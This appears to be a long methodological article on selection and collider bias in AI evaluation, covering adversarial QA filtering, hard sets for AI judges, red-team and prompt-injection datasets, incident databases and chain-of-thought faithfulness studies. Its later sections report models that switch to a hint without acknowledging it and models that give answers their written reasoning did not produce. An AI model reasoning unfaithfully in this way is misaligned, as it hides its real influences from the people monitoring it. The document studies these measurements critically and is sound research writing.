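People who try to fool a model may write different questions even before anyone discards the failed attempts. To separate the effects of writing and discarding, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned hundreds of paid writers to fool BERT, fool ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. All three groups saw the same passages and wrote five questions about each. Writers with a target model earned a bonus for every question it got wrong.

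The development sets for the ELECTRA part of the study had about 1,450 questions each. The set written without a model had 223 questions about dates, a random selection of those written to fool ELECTRA had 157, and the set that did fool it had 86. The incentive to fool ELECTRA led writers to ask fewer questions about dates, probably because they noticed that it handled dates well. Keeping only the successful questions removed many more date questions.

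The study mainly concerned training data, but its results also show how the target model fares on a test built from its failures. This table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key:

| Model | Original validation questions | New questions, no model to fool | New questions that fooled ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, the copy writers had to fool | 74.2 | 44.8 | 0 |
| ELECTRA, retrained on less data | 71.9 | 53.6 | 25.9 |
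| RoBERTa, same amount of data as the retrained ELECTRA | 71.5 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, same amount of data as the original ELECTRA | 73.5 | 64.5 | 49.2 |

After retraining, ELECTRA's score on the questions that had fooled it rose from 0% to 26%, which means many of its failures were specific to the original copy. The retrained model still trailed the comparable RoBERTa by 22 points on these questions, compared with 9 points on new questions written without a target model. RoBERTa's odds of being right were 1.5 times ELECTRA's on the new questions and 2.7 times ELECTRA's on those that had fooled ELECTRA. One would expect this if some of the weaknesses were common to ELECTRA models in general. However, Kaushik and colleagues did not design the study to measure this, and the retraining changed the amount of data as well as the random seed.

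Training on adversarial questions can also make a model look better on adversarial tests without making it better elsewhere. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 21.9% on the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the first model scored 60.0% and the second scored 66.4%. Which training data looked better depended on how each test's builders collected its questions.

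### Two hard sets for AI judges

Developers now often use language models to judge other models' answers, and hard test sets for these judges can have the same problem. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was correct, and the other contained one of four kinds of planted error, each equally common. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the team made two harder subsets.

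The first, Hard-Empirical, contains the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. Li and colleagues call this circular, because they chose the pairs using errors by the same judges they then compared. They built the second, Hard-Constructed, without using the judges' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven judges, rewrote existing pairs to add a minor flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one, which produced 139 usable pairs.

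On pairs where the worse answer left out an essential condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Hard-Empirical (70.5% to 59.2%, 39 pairs) but not on Hard-Constructed (33.3% to 36.7%, 30 pairs). With so few pairs, chance could account for the change. Sonnet was also the weakest judge of omissions in the full set of pairs, which suggests that the filter alone did not produce the Hard-Empirical result.

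The "at least one judge" rule discards only pairs that all seven judges got right, so it keeps every error from the filtering run and cannot change the judges' ranking on that run. But it divides the number of pairs by about 8.5, which multiplies every gap between error rates by the same factor. Haiku's lead on omissions amounted to four or five pairs, which would be less than one percentage point across the 523 omission pairs in the pool.

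The rule would be unfair to the original seven judges if someone added an eighth. The new judge's errors on the discarded pairs would not count, so it would look better than an equally good judge that had helped select the set.

The rule also lets weak judges strongly influence what counts as hard. Invented facts were the planted error in a quarter of the original pairs, but in 62% of Hard-Empirical. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 12.5% of the invented-fact pairs, so its errors alone would have put most of them in the set. Hard-Constructed has a more even mix of errors, with invented facts making up 28%, but its pairs are artificial in a different way, so neither result is clearly the better guide to ordinary judging.

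### Filtering with several models

A dataset builder might try to spread the disadvantage by using more than one filter model. Phang and colleagues suggested that a varied group might help, but they did not test this. They also noted that it would cost more and would not resolve disputed labels.

Recent benchmarks use model performance to select items in different ways. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, kept only multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or both answered incorrectly. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the hardest tasks in a pool of 599. It selected whole groups of tasks by their average score, so luck in any one answer affected the selection less than it would have if tasks were selected individually.

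The blind-spot example shows what such filters can and cannot do. Add a third model, C, that always fails yet another 100 of the 1,000 items and is otherwise right 80% of the time. All three models score 72% on the pool. The table assumes that A's and B's random errors are independent:

| The builder keeps an item if | Items kept | A, filtering run | A, fresh run | B, fresh run | C, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
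| A fails | 280 | 0% | 51% | 74% | 74% |
| A and B both fail | 72 | 0% | 58% | 58% | 76% |
| A or B fails | 488 | 43% | 64% | 64% | 74% |

Filtering items with both A and B puts those two models on equal terms but still gives C an unfair lead. The lead is 18 points if the filter keeps only items that both models failed, and 10 points if it keeps items that at least one failed. A benchmark filtered with the leading models from three companies could therefore compare those three fairly but overstate the progress of later models with different weaknesses.

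Results on a filtered dataset can depend heavily on the model used to filter it. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges, many of which had answer options that gave away the right choice. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed the items it usually got right. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

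Haiku's score stayed low, at 20.6%, in a later run through a different service, so bad luck in the filtering run does not explain it. The filter had selected items on which Haiku tends to prefer a wrong option. Other models that often chose the same options as Haiku tended to lose more from the filter. Across twelve models, the correlation between this agreement and the loss was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without one model that nearly always answered "A".

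The extra penalty for Haiku was less clear when models could see the questions. In a smaller sample, Haiku scored 23 points lower on retained items than on removed ones, and ten of the other twelve models scored 16 to 28 points lower. A filter based on one way of answering may therefore be unfair to the filter model when models answer that way, without being especially unfair to it on the ordinary exam.

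Ovcharov recommends filtering with models from several companies, although this keeps fewer items. But a model's company only roughly predicts its weaknesses. Sonnet, from the same company as Haiku, chose Haiku's preferred option 42% of the time, while models from Mistral, Amazon and Meta did so about half the time. A builder could choose filter models more reliably by measuring how often the candidates make the same mistakes.

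Builders sometimes check a filter by repeating it with another model. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a generator of research questions, used gpt-oss-120b as its filter model, and 78.8% of the questions it kept also survived a filter based on Llama 4 Maverick. The two filters therefore largely agree on which of these questions are hard. But Llama was the weaker model, and a weaker model usually fails most of what a stronger one fails. The overlap does not show whether either model is at a disadvantage on the questions it helped select, which would require comparing both models' scores with those of other models before and after filtering.

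## Red-team datasets that keep only successful attacks

A complete record of a red-teaming attempt contains the prompt or conversation, the name of the model, its response, and a verdict on whether the response was bad. The judge that gives the verdict can be a person, a program or another language model. Because an attack succeeds when the model fails, a dataset of successful attacks contains only model failures.

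If testers save only successful attacks, nobody can calculate how often the model fails or how a prompt's properties relate to its chance of success, because the failed attacks are missing. If 40% of the saved prompts are not in English, the model may handle other languages badly, or the testers may have written 40% of all their prompts in other languages. Collider bias can also make properties correlated in the saved prompts even if they were unrelated among all the attempts.

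### Long conversations in other languages

Suppose a model has 10,000 conversations, of which 10% are long and 10% are not in English, independently of each other. It gives a bad response in 1% of the conversations with neither property, 20% of those with only one, and 30% of those with both.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
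| Long, in English | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Short, not in English | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Long, not in English | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.71% | 471 |

Among the 471 failures, the odds ratio between length and language is (30 × 81) / (180 × 180), or 0.075. Only 14% of the long failed conversations are not in English, compared with 69% of the short ones. Someone who saw only the failures might think that people who write in other languages keep their conversations short. Long conversations in other languages have the highest failure rate, but they are the smallest group of failures, so a developer who set priorities by counting failures would deal with them last.

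### What failures alone can measure

Epidemiologists sometimes study only people who have a disease. In this case-only design, they measure the association among patients between two possible causes, typically a gene and an exposure such as smoking. According to *Non-hierarchical logistic models and case-only designs for assessing susceptibility* (1994), this is a valid way to measure how the two causes interact if they occur independently and the disease is rare. It is also more precise than an analysis of the full data. *Case-only approach applied in environmental epidemiology* adds that researchers can use the design when they have no suitable comparison group, which a success-only red-team dataset also lacks.

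When the two properties are unrelated in the source population, the odds ratio between them among the failures equals the bias factor derived earlier, which measures how far their joint effect departs from multiplication. In the conversation example, each property alone multiplies the failure rate by 20, so the two together would multiply it by 400 if their effects multiplied. They actually multiply it by 30, which gives a bias factor of 30 / 400 = 0.075. This number is misleading as a description of how people use the model, but it correctly describes how the model responds to the two properties.

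The match is exact for ratios of failure rates. Epidemiologists usually want the interaction term from a logistic regression, which compares odds. The two measures agree closely only if failures are rare in every group. A logistic regression on all 10,000 conversations would give 0.069.

A low odds ratio does not mean that the combination is safe. Even if the model failed in every long conversation in another language, the odds ratio would be only 0.25. *Departure from multiplicative interaction for catechol-O-methyltransferase genotype and active/passive exposure*, a breast cancer study, points out that many epidemiologists care more about departures from addition, which the design cannot assess. Adding the two effects in the example would give a failure rate of 39%. If the true rate were 60%, it would be far higher than addition predicts, yet the odds ratio among the failures would be 0.15.

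*Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* (Rundle, Bader and colleagues, 2022) describes another design, which divides cases by a feature that only cases have. For example, researchers compared smoking between bladder cancer patients with and without a certain tumor mutation. A red team could similarly compare the share of non-English prompts among privacy failures and among violent ones. An odds ratio of 2 might mean that writing in another language doubles the odds of a privacy failure and has no effect on violent ones. But data on failures alone can't rule out that it halves the odds of a violent failure and has no effect on privacy ones.

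### When testers choose what to try

The first design depends on the two properties being independent among all the attempts from which the failures came. This is often plausible for genes, since most people do not choose their exposures based on their genes. Rundle and colleagues argue that it rarely holds for injuries, where the causes are often behaviors. In their analysis of American pedestrian deaths, age was associated with whether the pedestrian had been drinking. This association would measure an interaction only if drinking did not vary with age in the general population, but surveys show that it does vary. They also found several studies that compared drunk and sober pedestrian casualties, none of which mentioned the independence assumption.

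Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to work. Suppose the testers who write in other languages also prefer long conversations. Of 10,000 attempts, 10% are still long and 10% are still not in English, but 400 have both properties instead of 100. The same failure rates as before now produce 120 failures with both properties, 120 with only the first, 120 with only the second, and 84 with neither. The odds ratio is now 0.7, so an analyst who assumed the two properties were independent across attempts would conclude that their effects almost multiply, although the model has not changed.

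An analyst who knows why the properties are associated can adjust for the cause, for instance by comparing attempts by the same tester. Rundle and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice because case records seldom include the necessary information. Red-teamers may also try similar prompts after a success, so even one tester's attempts can have associated properties.

### Datasets with and without the failed attempts

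*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) released every submission to a contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorized message. Each of the 461,640 records identifies the target model, the defense, the team and the stages the attack passed. An attack succeeded only if it escaped detection and made the assistant use its email tool correctly. In the full data, detected attacks triggered the tool much more often than undetected ones. A dataset of only successful attacks could not show this, because every attack in it would have triggered the tool and escaped detection.

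About 3,000 of the contest's 208,095 unique prompts succeeded at both stages, and the team suggests using these as a separate test set. Some of the other submissions were not real attacks, and the records include a label for this. Analysts who keep every attempt therefore still have to decide which ones to count in the denominator.

Other datasets contain only attacks that worked. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compiled human red-teamers' successful submissions and recorded how long each one took. The red-teamers' notes also mention other ideas they tried, which preserves a little information about failed attempts. For the ART benchmark, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) selected 4,700 attacks from a competition by first applying a stricter judge, then taking up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behavior.

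A later competition shows how much an attack success rate depends on its denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts to make AI agents follow hidden instructions. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 13% of submissions. Some unsubmitted attempts may also have worked.

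The team then built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks and ran them all on the same models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded 8.5% of the time during the competition, and 45% of the benchmark attacks succeeded against it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.5% and 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues expected the rise because every attack in the benchmark had already succeeded against at least one model. Many attacks failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally worked against, which is an example of regression to the mean.

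The most robust models in the competition were also the most robust on the benchmark, but the order of the most vulnerable models changed. Gemini was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse on the benchmark. The benchmark includes at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so a model that failed hundreds of times in one scenario contributes no more attacks than a model that failed nine times. This cap may explain part of the change.

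The difficulty of a success-only set also depends on which models the testers attacked. The 44 benchmark attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler possibility is that only unusually strong attacks work on a robust model. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for use on other models, which would make attacks seem to transfer better.

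The organizers tried to spread participants' effort across the models by hiding the models' names and randomizing which one appeared first. Most models faced 130 to 160 participants, and this number had no clear relation to a model's failure rate. This makes the comparison between models more credible, but it does not make the properties of the prompts independent, because participants still chose what to write and which scenarios to attempt.

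### How often someone tried

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so whether a prompt counts as a failure also depends on the number of tries. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They tested each prompt 5 times on two small models, then 150 times in a separate run.

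| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Bad responses, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of bad responses hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that gets a bad response 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in 5 tries and a 78% chance in 150. If every prompt has this 1% rate, but testers try prompts on one topic 5 times each and prompts on another 150 times each, a prompt on the second topic is 16 times as likely to enter a dataset of failures.

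The number of tries also changes the size of the collider bias. Suppose each try has the failure rates from the conversation example, and the testers keep a conversation if any try fails. The odds ratio between length and language among the kept conversations is 0.075 with one try, 0.09 with five, and 0.78 with 150. With 150 tries, most conversations fail at least once, so little selection remains.

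Some of the additional failures in the AIRBench study are probably judging errors. One of the researchers rated 200 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels and agreed with 81% of its failure verdicts. Over 150 tries, even a judge that wrongly flags one good response in a thousand would report a failure for 14% of prompts that the model always answers safely.

Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which prompts would fail in the longer run after passing all five tries in the shorter one. The 10% of these prompts that their method ranked riskiest accounted for 25% of the later failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Such a ranking helps a team find failures with fewer tries. But if the team tries some prompts more often because of their content, that content affects which failures it records, even if it doesn't affect the model. The researchers warn against treating the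 failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for all prompts.

### Comparing attack success rates

Keeping every attempt lets researchers calculate a success rate, but two such rates may still not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and that the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

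They give an example that violates the first condition. A study reported that one attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, while for the second they judged a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being bad, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues ran unmodified prompts 50 times each on one model and got at least one bad response for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialized methods on that model, using a slightly different judge.

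The second condition fails if the prompts do not ask for anything harmful. One published set has ten prompts that supposedly break OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one, and that seven were borderline. Models answer harmless requests readily, so prompts like these make up a larger share of the "successful attacks" than of the attempts. In the same way, keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys.

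Judges cause a similar problem. The measured success rate is

**measured rate = d × s + e × (1 − s)**

where s is the true success rate, d is the share of bad responses that the judge detects, and e is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. In an example from the paper, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each model.

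These errors do more damage in a success-only dataset when real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge detects 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, then 69% of the recorded successes are false. A stricter second judge, like the one used for the ART benchmark, can remove many of these false successes. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often cannot correct problems of either kind afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs.

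### Safety tests built from past failures

Developers also build safety tests from conversations that their earlier models handled badly, and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a set called Production Benchmarks, built around cases where existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI warns in the card that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In its earlier card for GPT-5, OpenAI described the set as "representative of production data". The newer description, "representative of challenging examples from production data", is more accurate.

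The GPT-5.6 card also gives estimates that do not depend on past failures. OpenAI drew a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 responses would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI used the method to estimate GPT-5.5's violation rates, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media, so the estimates still do not cover all use of ChatGPT.

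OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning about Production Benchmarks and adds similar ones for other tests. One test of factual accuracy uses conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing errors. OpenAI expects error rates on it to be much higher than in ordinary use. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably has too few mistakes on subjects users cannot easily check.

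Another test consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected for this reason. Some of Astra's lead over them may therefore come from building the test out of earlier models' failures, rather than from real improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This helps show that Astra did not just learn to resist familiar attacks, but the test is still unfair to the older models.

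Two other results are less exposed to this problem. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt to whichever model they face. And in a simulation based on OpenAI employees' own coding tasks, it received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Incident databases

AI incident databases collect reports of harm from systems in use. A harmful event usually enters one only if someone notices it, a journalist covers it and someone submits the article. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes this process in the AI Incident Database, where nearly all reports come from English-language media. A single prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time, so the number of reports is a poor measure of public attention.

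Other studies describe what the databases tend to miss. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyzed 1,901 incidents and notes that databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that reports are skewed toward sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

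Uneven coverage makes a database unrepresentative, and it can also cause collider bias. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 harmful events involve a famous company, 10% are severe, and the two properties are independent. The press reports 1% of the events with neither property, 10% of those that only involve a famous company, 20% of those that are only severe, and 40% of those with both. Severe events then make up 31% of the reported events at famous companies and 69% of those at other companies. A reader could wrongly conclude that less-known companies cause worse harm. Even if the press reported every severe event at a famous company, the share at famous companies would rise to only 53%.

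Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret, because the counts depend on how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often that use causes harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the twelve entries described individual cases, while three described safety tests and three were summaries that could each cover many people.

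Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately and comparing their trends, because a constant bias affects trends less than totals. But the bias may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while journalists may lose interest in incidents as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger, in which case incident counts would increasingly understate the harm.

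Better denominators would have to come from the organizations that use AI systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting their internal audit data, including records of near misses, or failures caught before they caused harm. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting near misses, but health care AI and content moderation have less standardized ones.

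## Analysing only correct answers, or only answers that changed

A researcher who keeps every item can still select among a model's responses. This happens in research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. People who monitor AI systems read this text for signs of bad reasoning or bad intentions, and it is most useful if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers measuring faithfulness sometimes count only correct answers, or only answers that changed when they added a hint.

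### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) describes faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is hard to observe, so researchers study the model's behavior instead. Some change one written step and check whether the answer changes to match. Others add a hint to the question, for example that a Stanford professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

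The written text can be accurate even when the answer doesn't depend on it. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* gives the example of a very easy question, where the same hidden reasoning may produce both the text and the answer. Editing the text would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the original text described the reasoning correctly.

Correctness is a collider because a model can be right for several reasons. Leaving out wrong answers can still be justified. A study of how often models reach right answers by invalid steps has to look at right answers. Wrong answers are also harder to interpret, because a model that never understood the problem may change its answer after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit.

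### Reliance and shortcuts

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. It relies on its written reasoning in half of them and, independently, has a shortcut, such as a memorized answer, in half. A response is correct if the model relies on its reasoning, has a shortcut, or both, and is wrong otherwise.

| Kind of response | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on reasoning, has a shortcut | 250 | 250 |
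| Relies on reasoning, no shortcut | 250 | 250 |
| Does not rely on reasoning, has a shortcut | 250 | 250 |
| Neither | 250 | 0 |

The model relies on its reasoning in 50% of all responses but in 67% of the correct ones. Among correct responses, the rate is 100% without a shortcut, because nothing else could have produced the right answer, and 50% with one. Someone who saw only the correct answers might conclude that a shortcut makes models rely on their reasoning less often, although across all responses the rate is 50% with or without a shortcut.

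The rise from 50% to 67% is enrichment, and the false link between shortcuts and reliance is collider bias. They can vary separately. If no response had a shortcut, the link would disappear, but every correct answer would rely on reasoning, so the enrichment would grow from 17 to 50 percentage points.

Lucky guesses weaken both effects. If the questions have four options and the model guesses when it has neither reasoning nor a shortcut, a quarter of its guesses are correct. Reliance is then 62% among correct answers and 80% among correct answers without a shortcut.

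### The size of the gap

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive a formula for how much the restriction to correct answers changes a faithfulness score. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes as it should after an edit, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of A among correct answers minus its average among all answers:

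**gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)**

P(C = 1) is the model's accuracy. The covariance, Cov(A, C), is the share of responses where both A and C are 1, minus the product of the share where A is 1 and the share where C is 1. The formula follows because the average of A among correct answers is the share of responses where both A and C are 1, divided by the accuracy. Subtracting the overall average of A gives the gap.

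In the invented example, suppose the model responds properly to an edit exactly when it relies on its reasoning. The covariance is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.167, which is the 17-point difference between 50% and 67%. Guo's identity for wrong labels has the same form, with wrong labels in place of A and the images that the filter keeps in place of C.

The formula holds whatever the causes are, so it cannot reveal why A and C are related. For that, Pan and Pan draw a causal graph with seven variables: the task's difficulty, whether the model has a shortcut, whether it relies on its written reasoning, whether that reasoning is correct, whether the answer is correct, whether the researcher edits the task, and whether the model then responds properly. The graph allows several explanations for a gap:

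- Difficult tasks may lower both accuracy and the chance of a proper response to the edit. The correct answers then come disproportionately from easy tasks. Difficulty is a common cause here, not a collider.
- Reliance and shortcuts may both lead to correct answers, as in the invented example. Restricting the data to correct answers then links the two.
- Correct written reasoning may make both a correct answer and a proper response to the edit more likely.

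For the special case in the invented example, where either reliance or a shortcut guarantees a correct answer, Pan and Pan obtain

**gap = r × (1 − r) × (1 − s) / (r + (1 − r) × s)**

where r is the share of responses that rely on written reasoning and s is the share with a shortcut. With both at 0.5, this again gives 0.167. The gap shrinks as shortcuts become more common, and it disappears if the model always or never relies on its reasoning.

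In a more general version of the model, keeping only correct answers can reverse a ranking. One of Pan and Pan's invented models relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and another 70% of the time, but among correct answers the figures are 50% and 31%. This reversal depends on the odd assumption that a model relying on its reasoning without a shortcut is right only 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that uses neither. When they raised the 0.1% to 10%, only 3 of the 39,999 combinations they tried produced a reversal.

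### Which responses earlier papers counted

Pan and Pan also examined which responses each analysis counted in 18 papers. They discuss two papers that analysed only correct answers in some of their work. Arcuschin and colleagues did this when looking for shortcuts in answers to Putnam mathematics competition problems, but used all the retained question pairs in a separate analysis. Bogdan and colleagues studied the importance of individual reasoning steps in correct MMLU responses, but used a balanced mix of correct and incorrect answers for a set of maths problems.

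Martin Tutek and colleagues instead compared only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. Some researchers used correct answers only as training data or as examples for people to rate. This does not restrict which responses count toward the final score. Pan and Pan chose the papers for their relevance instead of sampling the field, so their review cannot show how common these practices are.

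### An experiment with arithmetic tasks

To measure the gap in real models, Pan and Pan used short networks of whole-number calculations. A model attempted each task in its original form and, separately, in an edited form with one intermediate step set to a new value. A program calculated the right answer to both. The model counted as faithful on a task if it answered the edited version correctly, whether or not it had solved the original. Pan and Pan could therefore score faithfulness on every task and compare the tasks whose original form the model had solved with the full set.

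| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | Faithful, all answers | Faithful, correct answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

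GLM-5.3 solved 515 of the original tasks and the edited versions of 299 of these (58.1%). Of the 485 it failed, it solved the edited versions of 208 (42.9%). The gap was statistically significant for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash but not for the other two models, which had fewer tasks. Across all four, the odds ratio between solving the original and solving the edited version was 1.70. Without GLM-5.3, the evidence is weaker but still significant (p = 0.025). Two further models solved every original task, so their gap had to be zero.

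This test measures faithfulness only indirectly. The edit changed a step in the task, not the text the model had written, and the model started over on the edited version. A high score shows that the model can use the new value, but not that its written reasoning produced its original answer. We would also expect a model that solves a problem to be more likely to solve a slightly changed version of it.

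### What might explain the gap

The number of operations in a task accounts for part of the gap. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the original tasks with one editable operation and 30% of those with eleven, so short tasks are overrepresented among its correct answers. It also did best on the edited versions of the shortest tasks, getting 92% correct. Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by number of operations and split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Differences between groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (95% interval 27% to 69%), or 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

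That share is not an estimate of how much of the gap difficulty causes, because operation count is a crude measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 55% of the edited tasks with eleven operations but only 38% of those with three. When Pan and Pan instead used the size of the change in the right answer, it accounted for only 26.6% of the gap. They also tried inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of response that the restriction tends to remove. Weighting by operation count closed 23% to 34% of the gap. The rest may come from aspects of difficulty that the count misses, or from something else.

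The study does not show that shortcuts caused any of the gap. The tasks included a planted cue that stated a possible answer, and Pan and Pan's detector found no use of it in the main runs. The detector could easily have missed some cases, because it flagged a response only if the answer matched the cue and either the text mentioned the cue or the answer was wrong. It would not have flagged a model that copied a correct cue without mentioning it. In another check, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54% of the edited tasks when the original cue was correct and 55% when it was wrong. This small difference gives no sign that the model used the cue, but it does not rule that out.

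Their formula for shortcuts also fits the results badly. It predicts a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3, and its predictions for the four models are 6 to 12 times too large. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the formula fits only if the share of responses with a shortcut is negative, which is impossible. Pan and Pan therefore do not attribute the measured gaps to the collider. They found that correct answers had higher faithfulness scores on these arithmetic tasks, but they did not test ordinary language tasks, where there is often no single right answer after an edit.

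In small separate tests, Pan and Pan did get some models to use a cue by telling them to rely on a stated value. When that value was wrong, DeepSeek V4 Pro followed it in 12 of 12 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6 of 6 and Kimi K3 in 2 of 6, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. In one case, the model worked out the right value and then gave the wrong one. An analysis of only correct answers would exclude all of these responses, which are among the clearest examples of answers that did not come from the written calculation.

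Pan and Pan recommend using every response whenever researchers can score an edit's effect on wrong answers as well as right ones. This removes the selection, but some wrong answers may still change to the expected value by coincidence.

### Answers that switch to a hint

Restricting the data is appropriate when the research question is about the restricted group. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked whether models acknowledge the hints they use. They counted only cases where adding a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence to acknowledge, so including those cases would make the result harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the counted cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

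Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a similar rule to 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. One kind only reordered the options. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

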